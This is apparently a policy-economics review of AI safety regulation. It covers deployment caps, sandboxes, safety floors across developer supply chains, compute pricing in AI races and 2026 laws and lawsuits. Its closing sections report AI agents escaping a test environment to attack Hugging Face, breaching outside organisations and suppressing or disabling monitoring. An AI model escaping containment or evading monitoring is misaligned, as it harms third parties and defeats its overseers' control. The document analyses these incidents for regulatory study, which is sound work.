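| What the firm learns | Welfare without a limit | Welfare with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −200 | 2.5 |
| Detects half of harmful technologies | −62.5 | 5 |
| Detects all harmful technologies | 75 | 7.5 |

The limit guarantees at least 2.5. The firm stops before reaching the limit only if it comes to think harm is more likely than safety, and a regulator with the same information would then want to stop too. A tax on each unit could make the firm stop when the regulator would want it to continue.

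The regulator gives up a lot for the guarantee if the firm is good at finding harm. In this case, the limit does better only if the firm would detect fewer than three-quarters of harmful technologies. A regulator with good evidence that the firm would detect more than that should not plan for the worst case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a little information can leave welfare lower than none. Suppose the chance of safety is only 40 per cent, so a firm with no further information would not deploy. If a test that catches 36 per cent of harmful technologies finds nothing, the firm's confidence in safety rises to 51 per cent. The firm then deploys all 100 units, and expected welfare falls from zero to about −382. They call this weak optimism, meaning that the firm becomes just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

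Koh and Sanguanmoo find that learning is most damaging when the firm grows more confident because no disaster has happened yet. This is a natural but poor way to learn about rare catastrophes. As the example of the careful and careless firms showed, a clean record is nearly worthless as evidence. In a November 2025 revision, they apply the result to an argument by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They answer that such learning should not reassure a regulator unless there is also a strict limit.

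The regulator should adjust the limit as it learns. If public evidence raised the chance of safety in the first case from 75 to 90 per cent, and the regulator expected to learn nothing more, the limit would rise from 10 to 40. The regulator should not adjust the limit in response to the firm's reports. In the worst case the firm has learned nothing, so no scheme for rewarding reports can improve on the guarantee, and Laffont and Tirole's menus serve no purpose.

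Limited liability is one reason to have a limit on deployment at all. The 2024 version shows that a charge with a ceiling closes only part of the gap between what the firm wants and what the regulator wants. In the first case, a firm that can pay 40 covers all the external harm up to a deployment of 20. Beyond that, outsiders bear the harm the firm cannot pay for. The regulator could then raise the limit from 10 to 20 and keep its guarantee of 2.5, because the firm takes all the harm into account up to that point. Liability and limits therefore work well together here, although Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the best combination to later research.

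Regulators call controlled trials of this kind sandboxes. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial technology in 2015, and regulators had started about a hundred by 2023. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025) describes the typical sandbox as a mixture of relaxed rules and official guidance, whereas the sandbox in the theory is mainly a limit on deployment. Allen finds evidence that sandboxes help participating firms, but no evidence on whether they improve regulation or benefit anyone else.

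### Firms that would rather not know

According to the 2025 revision, a regulator can run Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox even if it cannot bind itself. If the firm stops early, the regulator infers that stopping is best for it too, so it has no reason to offer better terms. Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator doesn't need to commit in advance either, because the decision it will want to make after the test is the efficient one. In both models, the firm learns about harm just by deploying. When a firm must choose whether to look for harm, the prospect of the regulator deciding efficiently afterwards can discourage it from looking.

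In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. More investigation makes the product less likely to succeed, and the firm cannot hide what it finds. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, when it can investigate, ban the product, or fine the firm for a known harm. The regulator cares about consumers and counts fines as a gain to them, but ignores the firm's profit. A law fixes in advance how large the fines are, whether the regulator may ban a product without proof of harm, and how much it can spend on investigation.

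Figueroa and colleagues find that any law that leads to efficient decisions after launch gives the firm no reason to investigate beforehand. Suppose a product earns the firm 40, benefits consumers by 60, and causes harm of either 20 or 140 with equal probability. The expected harm is 80, less than the total benefit of 100, so it is efficient to allow the product if nobody knows the harm. The firm then earns 40 if it doesn't investigate. If it learns the size of the harm, it faces a ban half the time and earns at most 20 on average.

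The law could instead ban every product whose harm is unknown. The firm would then gain nothing by staying ignorant, so it would investigate. But some investigations fail to establish the harm, and the ban would block a product worth 20 on average. A government that counted profits as well as consumers' interests would want to lift the ban in that case, and a firm that expected this would not investigate. The ban therefore gives the firm a reason to investigate only if the government will enforce it even when doing so is wasteful.

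The value of such a threat depends on how good the firm's investigations are. Knowing the harm in advance raises the product's expected value from 20 to 40, because society avoids the harmful version. If the regulator cannot investigate and the firm's investigation costs nothing, the threat is worthwhile only if the firm has more than a 50% chance of finding the answer. Figueroa and colleagues note that a regime in which the firm earns nothing without proof can also lead it to spend too much on investigation and too little on making the product work.

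A different problem arises when the expected harm is large. Suppose the harm is either 80 or 200 with equal probability. The efficient decision is then to ban the product unless someone proves that the harm is only 80, in which case allowing it produces a net gain of 20. If the fine is L, the regulator receives L − 20 of this gain and the firm receives 40 − L. The regulator will investigate as hard as it should only if it receives the whole 20, which requires a fine of 40. But the firm then earns nothing from proving its case, so it leaves the work to the regulator.

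A fine of 30 would give each of them 10, which is half the proper incentive. Figueroa and colleagues therefore suggest leniency towards firms that reveal a harm themselves, especially when the technology is hard for regulators to understand. If the regulator can investigate cheaply, it may be better for society to let the firm concentrate on its product.

The regulator must also commit to leniency. Once the firm has revealed a harm of 80, the regulator could raise the fine from 30 to 40, and the firm would have no better choice than to pay. A firm that expects this will not investigate, so the law has to fix the lower fine before the investigation begins.

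The same reluctance could weaken a mandatory test. A developer might give the system to the required million users and then examine very little of what they do with it. Since the developer may profit from a test that finds nothing, the regulator would have to specify what data the developer collects or let someone else analyse the data.

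## Supply chains and races among several AI firms

Most of the principal-agent models discussed so far have a single firm responding to the regulator. In AI, one company often builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it for particular jobs, such as screening patients or answering travellers' questions. A rule aimed at one company can change how much safety work another finds worthwhile. Developers also race each other to build the best AI model, which affects how they use any resource that the regulator makes cheaper or more expensive.

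### A weak floor on the downstream firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for one use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer brings the model to a safety level y, and the specialist raises it to z. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

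In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals its safety level, z. Reaching level y costs the developer y², and raising it from y to z costs the specialist (z − y)². If the developer receives a share q of the revenue, its profit is qz − y² and the specialist's is (1 − q)z − (z − y)².

The specialist moves last and, without a floor, adds (1 − q)/2 to the safety level however safe the model already is. The developer therefore knows that each unit of its work raises the final level by a full unit, and it chooses y = q/2. Final safety is 0.5 for any q. If the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

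Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds, and sets no floor for the developer. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 itself. It does so because the work costs 0.2401 and its half of the revenue is 0.245. The developer also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it would earn without the rule. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

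Without the floor, a developer that did nothing would share in a product with a safety level of only 0.25. The floor makes the specialist raise safety to the required level, so the developer can free-ride on the specialist's work. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that gives both companies a share, some floor on the specialist lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. In their numerical example, after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49, the companies renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit. The developer's share rises from 50 to about 88 per cent and the specialist earns nothing. Each contributes 0.245, so safety again ends at 0.49.

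In the firewall example, a standard below the level the firm would choose anyway changed nothing, because only one firm was choosing. With two firms, such a standard can do harm, though it limits that harm by preventing safety from falling below the standard. The danger is greatest when a regulator sets a low standard as a backstop and counts on companies to keep exceeding it. In this model, a standard at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

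### Floors on both companies

The unregulated companies do too little safety work even to maximise their joint profit. Each pays for all of its own work but receives half of the resulting revenue, so it does half as much as would maximise that profit. Joint profit would be highest if each contributed 0.5, bringing the product to 1.

A promise by each firm to contribute 0.5 would not hold. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25 by adding only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product remove this option. The table assumes an equal split of revenue.

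| Floor | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

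When both companies face safety floors, safety doubles and both earn more than they do without regulation. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device and suggest that it may explain why some companies ask to be regulated. They prove that for any split that gives each company a share, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefits both.

A strict floor on the specialist alone reaches the same level of safety in this example. The developer then does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. The upstream floor adds no safety here, but it divides the work and the profit more evenly. The more even split matters if the regulator misjudges costs, because a specialist that only breaks even will leave if its costs turn out slightly higher.

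Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 numerical cases of a version in which companies choose both performance and safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired, and floors of 0.5 and 1 gave the highest joint profit.

The model leaves out harm to outsiders, so "better off" refers only to the two companies. They would like the regulator to stop at a final level of 1, but they could share the work and still break even at 2. A regulator concerned about outsiders might want a level between 1 and 2, in which case the companies would not welcome every increase.

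### A supply chain in which the floor does not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfire in a model where one provider serves several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the losses from such accidents, through damaged reputations or fines. The provider does not bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer AI model.

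The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for training. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Next, each firm decides how much further safety data to collect, and finally the firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Let N be the provider's data and K a firm's own. The provider's data is less relevant to any one firm's business, so it is worth only N^ρ to the firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The firm's cost per unit of output is

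a + b/(K + N^ρ)^β,

where the second part is the cost of accidents that more data would prevent. If data costs the firm c per unit, and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises, the firm wants a total of

T = (βbA/c)^(1/(1+β)).

Each downstream firm collects whatever data is missing, so K = T − N^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already supplied T. This model therefore also has free-riding, but here the downstream firms free-ride on the provider, each collecting one unit less for every useful unit of data the provider adds.

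In an invented example, ten firms each want T = 8. Data costs everyone 1 per unit, and N units of the provider's data are worth √N to each firm. Each firm pays a fixed subscription, and bargaining gives the provider half of what its data saves the firm. The provider therefore chooses N to maximise 5√N − N, which gives N = 6.25. This is worth 2.5 to each firm, so each firm adds 5.5 to reach 8.

If the regulator requires a total of 7, nothing changes. If it requires 10, each firm collects 7.5 instead of 5.5. The provider still collects 6.25, because another unit of its data saves the firms as much as before. Tsoy proves more generally that a minimum requirement on the firms never reduces the provider's investment or the total.

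A floor on the provider's data may not raise final safety either. The provider collects less data than would maximize the firms' joint profit, because it pays the full cost and receives half of the savings. Joint profit varies with the amount of data, N, as 10√N − N, which is highest at N = 25. If the regulator requires 25 units, the provider spends 18.75 more and the firms save another 25 between them, but each firm's total remains 8, so the floor lowers the cost of safety without raising its level. The floor would make the product safer only if it exceeded 64 units.

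Competition strengthens the firms' motive for safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. With five firms selling fairly similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm's target is about 1.5 times the level that would maximise the industry's profit. But when more firms enter, each earns less and has less reason to invest, so its target falls.

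In Tsoy's model, if the regulator transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. For this result, Tsoy assumes that the provider and each firm bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety work. New liability increases safety investment if safety work can prevent most of the accidents covered. Otherwise, it may reduce investment because it makes the whole business less profitable.

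Tsoy also finds that counting harm to consumers does not always justify more safety work. Safety work reduces accidents, which lowers firms' costs and leads them to produce more. If training cannot prevent some of the harm, the extra output increases that harm. This is the old problem of care and activity, but here the safety work itself increases activity.

### When the firms agree on the price

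Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to two features of their model: it assumes quadratic costs, and it does not directly model downstream competition and bargaining. The two models do differ in all these respects. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a single specialist's costs depend on how much it improves the product. In Tsoy's, several rivals buy data at a constant price, and each additional unit reduces accidents by less than the one before.

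The difference in bargaining alone removes the backfire from the numerical example. This version keeps Laufer and colleagues' costs and single specialist, but the companies negotiate a fixed fee after the developer has done its safety work and split the remaining gain equally. Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, so final safety is 0.75. A floor of 0.7 then has no effect, and a floor of 0.9 raises the developer's contribution to 0.3.

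When the developer and the specialist agree on revenue shares in advance, the developer earns money from its safety work only if that work makes the final product safer. Under a binding safety floor on the specialist, the developer's work doesn't make the product safer, because the specialist has to reach the floor anyway. When the two companies negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work, the developer can also charge for the work it saves the specialist, and a stricter floor makes that saving more valuable. A regulator considering a downstream floor should therefore find out whether developers' prices reflect the safety work they have already done.

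Both models assume that the regulator can enforce the floor. In Laufer and colleagues' model, strict penalties ensure compliance, and Tsoy assumes a suitable audit with sufficiently large fines. The regulator doesn't need to observe either company's effort, but it must be able to measure the safety of the result. Tsoy limits the analysis to ordinary errors that become less common as companies add training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. A floor is hardest to enforce for catastrophic risks, because a long record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety.

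### The price of computing power

Developers of the most advanced models need large amounts of computing power, or compute, which they use both to improve performance and to make their systems safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a principal that cares about safety and can influence the price of compute. The principal may know everything about the developers and charge each a different price, but it cannot control how they divide their compute between safety and performance. If it could, it would make compute for safety cheaper.

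Each developer buys an amount X_P of compute for performance and X_S for safety. Its performance P and safety S are

P = b·X_P^g and S = a·X_S^s / P^k.

Here S is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so S = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. g and s measure how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, a and b are constants, and k measures how strongly performance reduces safety. If k is 1, a system that performs 1 per cent better is about 1 per cent less safe unless the developer spends more on safety.

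A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. If no disaster occurs, the winner receives a prize worth 1. If a disaster occurs, nobody receives the prize and every developer suffers a loss of D. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

S = (a/b^k) · X_S^s · X_P^(−kg).

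If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by t, its safety changes by a factor of t^(s − kg). When compute becomes more expensive, t is below 1, and safety rises only if s − kg is negative. A higher price therefore makes identical developers safer if and only if

k > s/g.

This argument depends on developers cutting both uses of compute in the same proportion. They roughly do, because at a given level of risk, the amount each developer wants to spend on each use doesn't depend on the price of compute. If the price quadruples, the same budgets buy a quarter as much. Developers then adjust their budgets as the risk changes, which in the cases below reduces the effect without reversing it.

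Suppose two identical developers each lose 0.5 in a disaster, and s and g are both 0.5, so the threshold for k is 1. The constants are chosen so that each developer starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster.

| k | Price of compute | Compute for performance | Compute for safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.041 | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 76.8% |
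| 1.5 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 81.0% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 83.2% |

When k is 0.5, cutting the compute used for performance and for safety to a quarter would lower each developer's odds of safety from 9 to 6.4. The developers respond to the greater danger by moving some money from performance to safety, so the odds settle at 7.1. When k is 1.5, the same cuts would raise the odds from 9 to 12.7, but the developers then shift spending towards performance and the odds settle at 10.4.

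In the second case, the higher price also raises each developer's expected profit, from 0.229 to 0.247. Both had been buying performance largely to keep up with each other, and at the higher price both buy less. Society may still lose from having a less capable AI system, a loss that is not included in the model. Jensen and colleagues judge policies by the chance of avoiding disaster rather than by total welfare.

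The condition resembles the one for a single firm, in which the effect of a limit depended on how defence changed with activity. To apply the condition, a regulator must know k, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate. They cite evidence that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve at similar rates as the models grow, which would put s/g near 1. But they acknowledge that how safety grows with compute has been studied far less than how performance does.

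### Subsidising one developer

With separate prices, the principal could make compute cheaper for one developer only. Suppose k is 1.5 and the other developer still pays 1.

| Price for the subsidised developer | Its chance of winning | Its chance of avoiding a disaster | Rival's chance of avoiding a disaster | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 19.0% |
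| 0.5 | 56% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 15.2% |

At half price, the subsidised developer more than doubles its compute for safety, but it also uses about 70 per cent more for performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster fall slightly. The rival becomes less likely to win the prize, so it has less to lose from a disaster and spends less on preventing one. Overall, the subsidy slightly raises the risk of a disaster in this example.

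At a hundredth of the price, the subsidised developer is so far ahead that more performance would gain it little, so it uses nearly eight times as much compute for safety as for performance. Its rival has little chance of winning and also spends less on performance, which makes the rival's own system safer. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of disaster approaches zero as one developer's price does, provided that the developers lose something in a disaster. They add that this may not hold if developers also value performance for its own sake.

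Jensen and colleagues calculated their results numerically because the equations have no convenient exact solution. Their program updates each developer's choice in response to the others' latest choices until no developer wants to change. They accepted a claim if it held at every combination of parameters they tested, and they describe these claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results. The scaling argument supports the condition on k, but they have no comparable formula for how large a subsidy must be before it helps.

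Safety also depends on which developer is subsidised. When any developer can cause a disaster and performance erodes safety strongly, subsidising the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than subsidising its weaker rival, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on the leader. But if the erosion is strong enough, subsidising nobody is safer still. If performance erodes safety little or not at all, subsidising the weaker developer is safer.

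Subsidising the more cautious developer is not always safer either. If caution means believing that safety is harder to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy is safer when the rival thinks safety is very much easier to achieve. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, it can reduce safety. If caution means expecting a disaster to be worse, subsidising the less cautious developer is often better, because a cautious developer that falls behind is less willing to cut corners to catch up.

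A newer working paper, which UChicago Harris describes, also finds that extra resources can make a race safer when there are few competitors, because developers can then spend more on both safety and new capabilities. Dziuda, one of its researchers, recommends supporting developers while limiting how many compete. The limits address a weakness of small subsidies, which help one developer but leave its rival in the race.

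However, developers may be hard to push out of a race. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the same model some firms continue even when they expect to lose by racing, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them even if they quit. Suppose a rival has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm would lose 2. A firm that quits still expects to lose 0.6, so it would rather stay if it expects to lose 0.5 by staying. A higher price of compute might not make such a firm leave, even if it has to spend more on racing than it expects to win.

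## How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Most of these models assume that a regulator cannot see a firm's safety work or penalise the firm enough to make it do that work, but can limit how much the firm deploys. They also assume that the firm knows how well protected it is. New laws, a run of security incidents and a lawsuit in 2026 provide evidence for checking these assumptions against frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

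### What regulators can see

| Jurisdiction | What large developers must provide | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Similar duties | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, summaries of risks from internal use, annual independent audit | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
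| European Union | Risk assessment and mitigation, notice of advanced models in development, documents and model access on request | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that California and New York have no equivalent, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028. Until then, American regulators will mostly see developers' own reports about themselves.

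The audits will check compliance, and each developer writes its own safety framework. To the extent that auditors measure a developer against that framework, a company that promises little will pass easily.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It first sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has few people to read the answers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), little more than one for each company that received a request.

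The assumption that effort is hidden holds only partly. Regulators can see frameworks, test reports and incident reports, but not how hard a company's engineers look for faults that no document mentions. Holmström and Milgrom's model of visible and hidden tasks fits better than a model in which all effort is hidden. It implies that stricter paperwork requirements could reduce safety if the people who write the reports would otherwise be looking for faults.

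### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have offered to show outsiders more than the law requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Evaluators with that access could see some of the effort that no checklist covers, because they could ask engineers what worries them.

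OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. One is Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also lists Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

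The evaluators have less access than Altman promised. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets the company choose which employees the evaluators may interview and withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

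In Blattner and colleagues' lending test, a partial description of an algorithm was useful because the regulator chose what the description covered. If the developer chooses, it can leave out the part where its interests diverge most from the public's. Apollo's agreement partly addresses this by letting Apollo explain publicly what limited its work.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague who believes the two former employees has a reason to keep quiet.

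Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. No government pays Faculty to be strict, as one would in Bova and colleagues' scheme, and a harsh report could cost Faculty other business.

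The developers also have some influence over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential material and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person who has dealt with the companies said that what they regard as trade secrets can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

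Even an evaluator with full access would have trouble measuring safety. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said that test results are hard to apply outside the test settings. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated a major incident at OpenAI that summer. They spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

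### Fines set against the gain from neglect

The maximum European fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

A fine of €1.5 billion is far less than the harm some people fear. A €200 billion disaster would cost more than a hundred times as much. But the fine punishes a breach of duty, so under the audit condition, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection only has to exceed what the developer saves by neglecting the duty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year. If the developer in the example could save €200 million by skipping required work, the fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above about 13 per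 cent.

In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even if detection were certain, these penalties would not deter a firm that stood to save $200 million unless the state could prove nearly 70 separate violations. According to BillTrack50, private citizens cannot sue under the law.

The assumption that penalties are too weak holds for Illinois but probably fails for European duties that the AI Office can verify. The Commission can also require corrective measures, which gives it some control over defence that the regulator in Choi's model lacks. It has this control only where it can tell whether a company has carried out the measures.

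### What lawsuits could add

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to make even the effort that nobody can verify. Limited assets are less of an obstacle to full payment here than for the small firms in the earlier examples, because the largest developers are seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars. A company of that size could pay for a billion-dollar accident but might not be able to pay for a far larger one, since its shares would lose much of their value after a catastrophe.

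For moderate harms, then, the main uncertainty is what courts will order. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over cyberattacks that its AI agents carried out, in the first case of its kind by a state. Bonta alleges breaches of consumer protection law and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. Bonta counts about 80 incidents, so if each were one violation, the total would be only $200,000. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people affected.

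Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Taking back profits is a weak deterrent on its own. If careless testing earns a company 100 and the state proves its case half the time, the company still expects to keep 50. The order Bonta seeks on how OpenAI tests its models could have more effect, because a court that supervised testing would directly control part of the company's effort.

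Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Personal liability could influence an executive whose company expects to survive any penalty, although no individual could pay for a catastrophe.

These cases show that developers already face some liability, but neither the standard of care nor the size of damages is settled. Kolstad and colleagues argue for backing uncertain liability with a regulatory minimum. Their argument therefore fits American developers better at present than the full-liability benchmark does.

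### Promises and laws that may change

At the White House in September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so the legal penalty in the audit condition is zero, and a company that ignored the accord would risk only its reputation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

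The basic game also assumes that the regulator commits to a policy before the firm responds, but American developers cannot be sure that the state laws will last. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would place outside evaluators in AI companies, so that it would override only less stringent state laws.

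Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A developer that thinks Congress is as likely as not to cancel the Illinois audits before 2028 will discount the penalties by half when deciding how much to invest now.

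### Harm before release

A limit on deployment can work only if the regulator controls the activity that causes the harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The public had no access to one of the two models involved, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and that some of the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A limit on the number of customers would not have covered this testing.

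A limit on release might even make harm inside the company more likely. In an invented example, a developer has 10 units of computing capacity. The last unit serving customers earns 10 minus the number of units serving customers, and the last unit used for internal research earns 6 minus the number of units used for research. The developer therefore gives 7 units to customers and 3 to research, so that the last unit in each use earns 3.

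Now suppose each unit causes external harm of 1 when it serves customers and 2 when it runs unreleased models. Total harm is 13. If the regulator caps customer service at 5 units, the developer moves the other 2 to unreleased models, where they still earn something, and total harm rises to 15. A cap on total computing capacity, or a price on compute like the one in Jensen and colleagues' model, would avoid this shift.

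The two-stage test proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues has a similar gap, because it limits only the number of users during the trial. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face had no outside users at the time. For systems that can act on their own, a safe trial also depends on isolating the test environment, which is a form of defensive effort.

Illinois law requires large developers to cover the risk from internal use in their safety frameworks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. This gives the state information about internal use but does not limit it.

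Regulators' powers to stop a release also vary by jurisdiction. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but Tam reports in *United States* that none had become law by November.

Anthropic's draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use only if there were a near-term risk of either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents the leading companies have disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale.

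A power to stop a model is cruder than Choi's cap, which allows some deployment. The difference may matter little when external harm is large, as in the financial-services case, where a complete ban did almost as well as the best cap. The high threshold in Anthropic's draft is a bigger weakness, because a court could not act on many smaller dangers whose combined harm was large.

The assumption that regulators control deployment thus partly holds for releases in Europe but mostly fails in the United States. It fails almost everywhere for training, testing and internal use. Choi's formulas for the best cap still apply to a bank that installs an AI system. For a developer, they would be useful only to a regulator that could also count and limit training, testing and internal use.

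### Whether developers know their own defences

In almost all the models, the firm knows how likely an accident is at each level of effort. The 2026 incidents give reason to doubt that AI developers know this. If a developer does not know what its spending achieves, even a regulator with perfect information about that spending would learn little from it.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident covers an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, about three months after the tests began in April. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company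 had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

In each case, the developer had a safeguard that worked less well than its staff believed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs before the July attack. Ignoring a warning is the hidden action of the standard models, because the company knows it has a problem and chooses not to fix it. But a company that missed a warning was mistaken about its own defences, and a penalty cannot make it correct an error it does not know about.

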